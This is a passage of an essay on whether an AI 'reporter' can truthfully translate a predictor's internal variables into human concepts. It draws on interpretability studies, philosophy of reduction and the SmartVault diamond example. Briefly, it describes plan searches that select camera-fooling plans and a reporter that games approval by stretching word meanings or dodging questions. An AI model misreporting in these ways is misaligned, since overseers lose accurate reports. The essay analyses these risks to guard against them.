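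This happens because training a sparse autoencoder typically includes a penalty equal to the total strength of its active features. Let $s$ be the direction for starting with S and $w$ the direction for the rest of what the model represents about "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activations contain $s + w$. Using separate features for $s$ and $w$ gives a penalty of 2. A single feature along $s + w$ reproduces the same activations with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so training favours the combined feature and switches off the general starts-with-S feature.

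A reporter that relied on the "starts with S" feature would be right about "sing", "salt" and "stone" but wrong about "short". "Short" is an ordinary word, not one at the edge of the domain, so testing a sample of words could easily miss the error.

It is also unclear whether the gaps in the first-letter feature come from the language model or from the autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues could read the first letter from the same activations with a probe trained on labelled words, so the language model's own representation seems more regular than the autoencoder's. In 2025 Bart Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested autoencoder, in which the first part of the feature list has to reproduce the activations without the rest, and found less absorption. At least some of the gaps therefore come from the autoencoder. Before concluding that a human concept has no single counterpart in a predictor,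 researchers need to check that a different method gives the same result.

### Emotion words

Researchers at Anthropic have also applied psychological terms to variables inside language models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the model's activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appear in neutral text, which left one direction, or emotion vector, per word.

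The emotion vectors respond to meaning and not only to vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues varied only the number of milligrams in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller. Activity along the vectors changed as the dose went from safe to dangerous.

The researchers also asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, from earning someone's trust to defrauding the elderly, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with activation along the "blissful" vector and at −0.74 with activation along the "hostile" vector. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win about 77% of comparisons after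 the increase, or 15% after the decrease.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and driven by the model's representations of emotion concepts. They stress that the mechanism may differ greatly from the human one and that their results don't imply that the model feels anything.

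The qualification is needed because they found that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and don't by themselves track any particular character's state, including the assistant's. The "desperate" vector may be active because a user has described an eviction notice. It therefore best matches the model's concept of desperation, not a state of being desperate. A similar variable in the vault's predictor would be active whenever diamonds were relevant to the scene, wherever the diamond was.

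A person's fear belongs to that person and usually lasts for a while. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a persistent state of that kind for the assistant, though they point out that the model could reconstruct one by looking back over earlier text. On the philosophers' range, this is a heavy revision of the concept. Something in the network influences choices and tone as an emotion would, but nothing found there corresponds to the emotion's owner or its duration. An active "angry" vector is therefore not enough for a reporter to answer "Yes" when asked whether the assistant is angry. The Luo Lab at Stanford, commenting on the study, calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in biological brains.

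### A workspace for words

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared store, the workspace, that the other processes can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims to have found something that plays this role in several Claude models.

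For each entry in the model's vocabulary, they computed the direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand texts, most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. Sums of a few such directions make up what they call the J-space. They tested what a direction does by swapping it for another and watching the output. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the direction for "spider" appears in its activations, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across fifty prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

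We can set the claims of the human theory beside the results, as with phlogiston.

| Workspace theory, for the brain | Language models, according to Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|
| People can report what is in the workspace | Swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" changes which sport the model names as the one it thought of |
| Many processes can use the same content | Identical swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question, and in 101 at double strength |
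| The workspace holds little at once | About 25 word directions at a time, and at most a tenth of the variation in the activations |
| Separate processors compete to enter it | Some competition, but no clearly separate processors |
| Signals circulate in loops | The signal passes through the layers once |

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has many of the workspace's functions but only some of its architecture. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, report in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, that the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. This suggests that the experiments are relevant to the theory, but it also means that the commentary wasn't a fully independent check.

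Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

So the model has at least two variables that could correspond to "the language of this passage", one used for talking and reasoning about the language and another for writing in it. They match in normal operation but differ after the swap. A reporter that read only the J-space would have answered "French" while the model was writing Spanish.

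Another of their tests shows a gap without any tampering. The model can continue a text with lines of even width, which requires it to keep a rough count of characters. While it does so, no number appears in the J-space. When the model is asked how long the line is, numbers do appear, and swapping them changes the answer from 46 to 65. A reporter that read only the J-space would miss the count the model uses while continuing the text.

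Such omissions occur because Gurnee and colleagues built the method to find what the model is disposed to say. Across concepts, about 93% of the variation in a concept's representation lies outside the J-space. The method also covers only concepts with one-token names, so "prompt injection", for instance, shows up as two unrelated words. It yields a list of words without showing how they relate, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" can't tell which belongs to which. At some places in the network, the top words make no sense to the people reading them.

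Their claim concerns access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. They take no position on whether any experience goes with it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post that reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise says that the result does not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences. Everyday speech uses "conscious" for both access and experience, much as geneticists once used "gene" for three things. If someone asked whether the model was conscious of the passage's language, a reporter could say that the information was available for report, but would have to add that it had no variable to consult about experience.

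## Identify, revise or eliminate: where the threshold lies

Many human words will match a predictor's variables only in part, as "conscious" does for a language model. Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide whether to identify, revise or eliminate such a concept. We can test each proposal on historical cases and then ask whether it would help a reporter that has to answer a person's question.

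### Degree and amount

Paul Churchland thinks theories match by degree, with no sharp threshold. According to McCauley's *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology* (1986), Churchland bases the degree on how many of the old theory's important statements have counterparts in the new one, and on how easily scientists can match them up. Most statements of phlogiston chemistry survive translation into oxygen chemistry, but the ones about phlogiston itself don't, so the statements have to be weighted by importance. Churchland doesn't provide those weights.

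McCauley reports that Churchland also judges common-sense psychology by its own record, which he thinks is poor on reasoning, emotion, perception, mental illness and learning. His complaint about beliefs and desires is therefore both that they fit neuroscience badly and that they explain little. Requiring both faults is more reasonable than eliminating concepts for bad fit alone, which would eliminate the concept of money. Engineers could check a word's record without looking inside a predictor, by testing whether people who use the word make good predictions with it. "Diamond" would do well on this test and "demon" would do badly. But a good record doesn't guarantee that a word names anything, as phlogiston shows.

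Matches may well come in degrees, but a reporter can't simply pass the degree on. If it answered that the diamond is "80% there", the owner would probably think there was a four in five chance of finding it. But a degree of match is not a probability, since an object that is certainly on the pedestal might fit the word "diamond" only fairly well.

Physicists have not kept or dropped concepts according to how much correction their theories needed. They kept temperature although the Boyle–Charles law needs correcting, and dropped caloric although its theory correctly predicts the temperature of mixed water. These cases count against the firmer rule that Bickle's measure of correction suggests, which would eliminate a concept whenever its theory needs more than some fixed amount of correction.

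As Endicott describes it, though, Bickle sorts a theory's properties individually in the middle of the range, reducing some and abandoning the rest as applying to nothing. A reporter could usefully do the same. If the owner believes that the diamond is cursed and asks where it is and whether the curse has passed to the thief, the reporter can answer the first question and reject the second. We then have to decide where the threshold lies for each word.

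### Rivals and levels

A predictor whose variables are all about atoms doesn't necessarily rule out diamonds. McCauley's 1986 paper explains why by distinguishing successive theories at one level of analysis from theories that describe different levels at the same time. Churchland assumes that if two theories are too different to match, one of them has to go. McCauley replies that this holds for successive theories at one level, such as phlogiston and oxygen chemistry, which gave conflicting accounts of burning, but not for psychology and neuroscience. Endicott credits the philosopher William Wimsatt with the same argument, that replacement makes sense only where two theories compete to explain the same things.

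On this view, no list of atoms could show that there are no diamonds, because describing something as atoms is compatible with calling it a diamond. That seems right, and it removes the most obvious way for a reporter to eliminate too much.

The rule is too strong in general, however. The theory that eliminated caloric was about molecules, which are far smaller than the bodies thought to contain the fluid. A defender could reply that the caloric theory was a claim about what heat consists of, so the two theories were rivals at the same level. But then levels belong to particular claims, not to words. "Diamonds scratch glass" is not about what diamonds are made of, so a theory of atoms can hardly refute it by having no word for diamonds. The theory does refute "A diamond is solid all the way through, with no gaps," which is about composition. A reporter would have to sort people's beliefs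 about diamonds in this way before it could use the rule.

The rule also doesn't protect a concept from rivals at its own level. McCauley himself thinks it reasonable to expect that common-sense psychology will eventually be eliminated. In a later essay, *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, he calls the Churchlands' picture oversimplified but allows that future science may eliminate some psychological theories. Some predictors could be such rivals. Suppose a medical predictor sorts patients into groups that cut across doctors' diagnoses, and forecasts recovery better than those diagnoses do. It describes the same patients at the same level as the doctors do, so the rule permits eliminating the diagnoses but doesn't specify when to do so.

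### Keeping what still explains

Robertson and Wilson (2023), in *Theoretical Relicts*, make a similar distinction and argue that an old theory can move from one side of it to the other. They call a reduction horizontal when a newer theory replaces an older one that answered the same questions less accurately. A reduction is vertical when the higher-level theory leaves out detail. Biology, for example, answers different questions than chemistry does, so it isn't a less accurate version of chemistry.

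They describe a procedure, which they call verticalization, for turning a horizontal reduction into a vertical one. It has two steps:

1. Restrict the old theory to the conditions in which it works. Newton's mechanics becomes a theory of slow-moving things.
2. Reinterpret what remains as a coarser description, which answers its questions only to a limited precision.

The result is a true theory that roughly describes some motion, rather than a false theory of all motion, and the things it mentions are as real as gases or viruses. Robertson and Wilson conclude that Newtonian space and time exist as higher-level features of a world whose deeper description uses spacetime.

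The second step relies on David Lewis's idea that a subject matter is a way of sorting possibilities into groups. The human node for the diamond's location sorts every possible arrangement of matter into a few groups, one of which is "Inside the SmartVault". Moving the diamond a millimetre along the pedestal doesn't change the group. So "Inside the SmartVault" is an exactly true answer to a coarser question, not an approximation to the diamond's exact coordinates. This helps explain how a reporter can be accurate without passing on everything the predictor represents.

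Robertson and Wilson notice that the procedure could save almost any theory. Thales thought that everything is made of water, which is true if we restrict it to ice cubes, and we could identify phlogiston with an absence of oxygen. They therefore apply the procedure only if the restricted theory still explains some relevant phenomenon better than the new theory does. Newton's mechanics explains why a ball missed the goal better than relativity does, so it passes. Phlogiston chemistry doesn't explain any relevant phenomenon better than oxygen chemistry does, so they eliminate phlogiston. They don't count questions that only the old theory raises, such as how much phlogiston the air contains. The verdict could change if someone later finds a relevant phenomenon that the old theory explains best.

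They want a standard for better explanations that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, and they mention several without choosing one. One is proportionality, on which an explanation should be no more specific than it needs to be. For example, the oxygen in the room explains why a piece of metal tarnished. The exact state of every quantum field in the room includes the oxygen, but most of that detail made no difference to the metal.

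The philosopher Juha Saatsi has objected that realism about old theories in their domains leads to contradiction, because Newton's theory includes a gravitational force and general relativity doesn't. Robertson and Wilson reply that "gravitational force" refers to different structure at different levels of description, and that restricting the old theory to its domain removes the claims that conflict. On their view, someone who asks how hard the Sun pulls on the Earth can get a true answer, about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ newtons. But whether that kind of pull fully accounts for Mercury's orbit is a question outside the domain, because Newton's theory doesn't predict a small part of the orbit's slow rotation.

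This is the most useful of the proposals so far, since it gives the right results for phlogiston, caloric and light rays, and doesn't rely only on the size of an error to do so. It has two weaknesses when we apply it to a reporter. The first is that people ask about things that explain very little. Whether this ring is the one somebody's grandmother wore may make no difference to anything the ring does, but it could be the only thing its owner wants to know. The second is that a better explanation might be partly one that makes calculation easier, as Robertson and Wilson allow. If so, a predictor that can follow every atom needs the concept of a diamond less than we do, and the case for keeping human concepts would weaken as predictors became more powerful. Proportionality doesn't have this consequence, so a reporter's designers should prefer a standard of that kind.

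### Words and values

Some of the disagreement over phlogiston is about what words refer to, so two chemists could agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether phlogiston exists. Robertson and Wilson mention a theory on which a word refers, roughly, to whatever caused the events that people introduced it to explain. C. L. Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg used that reasoning to argue that "ether" refers to whatever causes electromagnetic phenomena. Alexander Bird worried that "phlogiston" would then refer to oxygen, and Philip Kitcher accepted that it sometimes does. If a word instead refers only to what fits the beliefs people associate with it, "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

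In 1990, Stephen Stich and others argued that some networks leave no room for beliefs. By the time he published *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he had given up that argument because it depended on a disputed assumption about how words refer. He had also come to think that in some cases only social negotiation settles whether people keep using an old word.

Jewellers have been through such a negotiation over the word "diamond". In 2018 the US Federal Trade Commission removed "natural" from its definition, so that laboratory-grown stones now count, although nobody had discovered anything new about carbon. The commission still expects sellers to say that a stone is laboratory-grown, because a buyer who heard only "diamond" might pay too much. Had the commission kept the old definition, buyers would have needed the same information.

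Robertson and Wilson set reference aside because it doesn't explain why an old theory succeeded. A reporter can't do that, because the questions reach it in words, but it doesn't have to wait for a theory of reference either. Even if Kitcher is right, a person who hears that there is phlogiston in the room will expect a candle to go out sooner, whereas the candle would burn longer if the word referred to oxygen. What the listener will come to believe is therefore a better guide for the reporter than what the word strictly refers to.

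Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Rescuing the Utility Function* proposes a rule about values that we can also apply to words. By default, learning what something is made of shouldn't change how much we care about it. We should find what corresponds to it in the new picture and go on caring about that. For example, someone who likes being warm can go on liking it after learning that heat is the motion of molecules.

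This helps most when the old concept is badly wrong. No variable corresponds to the demon that a family believes is in a sick patient. But the family wanted the demon gone so that the patient would recover, and recovery does have a counterpart. A reporter could tell them that there was never a demon and that the seizures have stopped.

The rule doesn't specify in which respects a counterpart has to be near. For a factory that cuts glass, the nearest counterpart of a lost diamond is any diamond of the same size. For someone whose mother left them the stone, even a perfect copy isn't near. And sometimes people would reject the nearest counterpart. In *The Canterbury Tales*, Chaucer's Pardoner carries pigs' bones that he passes off as relics. A pilgrim who learned the truth wouldn't want to transfer their devotion to the pig. Elimination is the right result when, as here, what someone valued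 depended on the false part of their belief, and only that person can tell us whether it did.

### What a reporter can say

When a concept fits only in part, a reporter can answer the question plainly, answer it and add a correction, or say that the question assumes something false. A jeweller asked about a laboratory-grown stone answers and adds a correction.

A reporter can also teach a new word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend coining words both for human concepts that machines lack and for machine concepts that people lack. To demonstrate, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes the answers more varied. Those words conveyed human concepts to the machine. A reporter would usually need to teach people a machine concept, which is harder, because a person has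 to learn from examples and can't practise on a million of them. If people can't judge the examples themselves, they may learn only to repeat the reporter's label.

False retention is the error of answering a question plainly when the concept it uses doesn't fit. In the late 1840s, officials who believed that foul air caused disease had London's cesspools and sewers flushed into the Thames. Many Londoners drank from the river, and the flushing probably helped to spread cholera. The officials had some evidence for the concept of foul air, since it was correlated with disease, but it misled them about what to do.

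False elimination is the rejection of a concept that applies. Into the 1980s, some surgeons operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that babies so young could feel pain and treated their crying and stress as reflexes. This mistake can be hard to correct because people who have decided that a concept doesn't apply have no reason to look for evidence that it does, whereas false retention leaves them with a prediction that can fail.

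### A rule based on costs

We can make the comparison between answering and staying silent more definite with an invented example. Let $w$ be the value of having an answer, $L$ the loss if the answer misleads, and $e$ the probability that it does. Let silence be worth zero. A plain answer is then worth $w - eL$ on average, so it beats silence when

$$e < \frac{w}{L}.$$

With $w = 1$ and $L = 100$, the reporter should answer plainly if fewer than 1% of such answers mislead. With $L = 10{,}000$, the threshold is 0.01%. The same match between a word and a variable can therefore be good enough for a tourist wondering whether the diamond is on show but much too poor for an insurer about to pay a claim.

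The rule also applies to corrections. Suppose that $L = 100$ and that a plain answer misleads 3% of the time, so it is worth $1 - 3 = -2$. Adding a correction cuts the rate to 0.2% but subtracts 0.3 for the listener's time and attention. The corrected answer is worth $1 - 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.5$, which is better than silence. Corrections become less useful as they get longer, because people stop reading them.

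A single $L$ is a simplification. If the reporter wrongly says that the diamond is safe, the owner may lose it, whereas wrongly saying that it has gone only sends a guard on an unnecessary trip. With a loss of 10,000 for a false "Yes" and 10 for a false "No", the limits are 0.01% and 10%. The reporter could therefore reasonably say "No" on much weaker evidence than a "Yes" would require.

Silence is also rarely worth exactly zero. An owner who gets no answer may look at the camera and believe what it shows. If the camera misleads the owner 5% of the time, a reporter that misleads them 2% of the time is an improvement, even if the rule sets the threshold at 1%. But an owner who treats silence as a warning and sends someone to look may be better off with silence than with the reporter or the camera.

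A more serious problem is that $e$ depends on how the plans are chosen as well as on the reporter. Suppose that one plan in 20,000 leads to a misleading "Yes", a rate of 0.005%, which is below the stricter line. A search through a million plans would still include about fifty of them. If the search selects for plans that get a "Yes" and look good on camera, it may well pick one of the fifty, and the probability that the answer misleads about the chosen plan could be close to one. Engineers would have to estimate $e$ for plans that a strong search has selected, which are the plans they find hardest to check.

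The rule also assumes that there is a fact about which answers mislead. When a word fits only in part, that may be in dispute. Someone has to decide what the listener was entitled to expect from the word "diamond" before anyone can count the errors.

### Three cases in the vault

In the first case, a thief steals the diamond and leaves a glass copy. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a central example of undetected robbery. Under every proposal above, "diamond" is a good word that doesn't apply to glass, so the reporter should say "No". The only problem is getting the reporter to translate instead of imitating the person at the screen, not where the threshold lies. If the thief instead leaves a laboratory-grown diamond of the same cut, the answer depends on the wording. It should be "Yes" to "Is there a diamond on the pedestal?" and "No" to "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" The owner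 probably meant the second question even if they asked the first, so the reporter should mention the swap in either case.

In another case, somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms, over many years. Christiano and colleagues mention this as a non-central example of robbery. At every moment there is a diamond on the pedestal with the same shape and hardness, but it is unclear whether it is still the same diamond.

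The proposals for a threshold handle this question badly. No prediction about the stone needs correcting, so a measure of error would show a perfect match. Appealing to levels doesn't help, because describing the stone in terms of atoms doesn't conflict with describing it as a stone. On Robertson and Wilson's approach, we might restrict the ordinary theory of stones to conditions in which nobody is replacing their atoms, but then the theory would give no answer here. The cost rule can't be applied, since nobody can say which answer would be the error.

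The owner's purposes help more. A factory that owned the diamond would have lost nothing. An heir might feel robbed, and surely would if the thief had reassembled the original atoms elsewhere. Without information about which kind of owner is asking, the reporter can still report that a diamond is on the pedestal, that it looks as it always did, and that somebody has replaced all of its atoms. The owner can then decide what to call it. The reporter shouldn't answer with a bare "Yes", even if "the same diamond" turned out to be the correct description, because the owner would conclude that nothing had happened.

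The remaining case is a predictor with no variable for objects. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, while people think of solid objects that stay put. If someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago, Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer "Yes", although nothing in its description stays the same from one minute to the next. In the human model, "the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone had replaced the chair with one chosen to look like it, the resemblance would have a different explanation, and "It's just the same chair" would be wrong.

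Engineers could test for that difference inside a predictor by altering the fields at 7:05 to represent a chair with a scratched leg, then running the prediction forward. If the chair stays where it is, the scratch will be there at 7:06. If a stranger is about to bring in a replacement that they chose earlier, it won't be. So the missing variable is no reason to eliminate chairs, because a function of the fields behaves as chairs should. But if a predictor registered only the average brightness of the room, no function of its variables could distinguish one chair from two, and the reporter should say that the predictor doesn't track chairs.

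### The restriction to unambiguous questions

Christiano and colleagues deliberately leave cases like the gradual replacement out of their version of the problem, which they call narrow. To show that a training method fails, a critic must describe a case in which the reporter gives an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question about something whose effects people roughly understand. The wrong answer must be far from the right one. If the answers are estimates of a quantity, the gap must be large compared with the uncertainty and with any vagueness in how people define the quantity. With this margin, research can go ahead without a theory of borderline cases.

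They also suggest that the narrow version might be enough for safety. They argue that people mostly need to know whether the ordinary story about the world is still true, such as whether the people on camera look well because they are well. If it becomes ambiguous whether humans are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. An AI that keeps the world out of such cases never has to settle them, and people can take their time over the hard questions.

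In some of their examples, the reporter has to correct people where they had a belief that is now false, but not wherever the facts would surprise them. Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says "seven". Tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice, but a reporter may still put it down to chance, because people had no better explanation in mind. When Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people do have an explanation, which is that he knows the answer. If someone has replaced part of his brain with a machine that produces the word, a reporter that says he learned it at school is plainly wrong.

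They don't expect a reliable answer to whether a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch is really a strawberry. They would instead ask where it came from. A strawberry picked from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, has a history that people can trace back to a time before the AI did anything strange. This is a good way to avoid relying on the vague word "strawberry", but it favors strawberries with ordinary histories, and some people may be happy with an assembled one.

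Their treatment of miasma, the bad air that people once blamed for disease, is less convincing. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its users believe in miasma. If ten people fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real causes the pattern of illness that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner made the guests ill, the AI should say that it wasn't miasma. They add that the boundaries are fuzzy, that they wouldn't accept miasma as a test case, and that deciding what the AI should do is a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

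Their answer works for questions about who will fall ill together, but for questions about what to do, it could be as harmful as it was to the Londoners who drank from the Thames. Robertson and Wilson's standard would eliminate miasma, because germs explain the same illnesses better. The safer reply would be that there is no miasma and that the guests infected one another. Christiano and colleagues don't require that reply, because narrow elicitation doesn't include explaining new concepts to people.

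The argument that narrow questions are enough has a weak point, because borderline cases aren't always a sign that something has gone wrong. Hospitals keep some patients' hearts beating after their brains have permanently stopped working. The law in most countries counts these patients as dead, while some families regard them as alive. An AI that treated every such ambiguity as a sign of trouble would raise alarms in well-run intensive care units every day. To ignore the harmless ambiguities, it would need to know which ones they are. The reporter also has to recognise borderline cases in order to avoid them, so it needs some account of where "diamond" and "alive" stop applying clearly. That is easier than saying which side of the line each case falls on, but it is still part of the threshold problem.

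### Who sets the line

The threshold depends on three things, and different people know about each. Engineers can estimate how often people are misled by a word, and in what conditions. The person asking knows what the answer is for and how much a mistake would harm them. Everyone who uses a shared word has a say in its meaning, and when money depends on that meaning, a regulator or court often has to settle it.

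Companies that build reporters will be tempted to set all three themselves, because customers prefer a plain "Yes" and will be annoyed by a reporter that often says "Your question assumes something false." The people who bear the loss should have a say in $L$, even if the company chooses a default. A reasonable default is to state any correction that could change what the listener does next. Engineers would then have to predict people's decisions, and they can test those predictions, instead of judging which human concepts are real.

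The reporter shouldn't set the threshold by itself. If its training rewards answers that people accept, it can raise its score by stretching a word's meaning until it fits, or by rejecting any question on which its answer might be found wrong. Engineers can check for both if the reporter has to report which machine quantity it used for a word and how far that quantity departs from ordinary beliefs about what the word refers to.

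Christiano and colleagues' longer-term answer is to leave the hard decisions to people's later selves. Each person would judge only the next day or so, using questions that have clear answers, and would choose whom to trust with the decisions after that. By default, this would be themselves a day or so later. Over many such steps, people might learn enough to decide questions nobody can decide now, including what should count as a person or as a good life. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors at each step could carry the process off course, but point out that people run the same risk without AI.

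The plan depends on words like "safe" and "myself" keeping their meaning, or changing only in ways that people would accept. Each day's change might be too small for anyone to object to, as with the diamond's atoms. People could guard against this gradual change by recording what they meant at the start, with examples, and checking from time to time how much of that record the current usage still fits.
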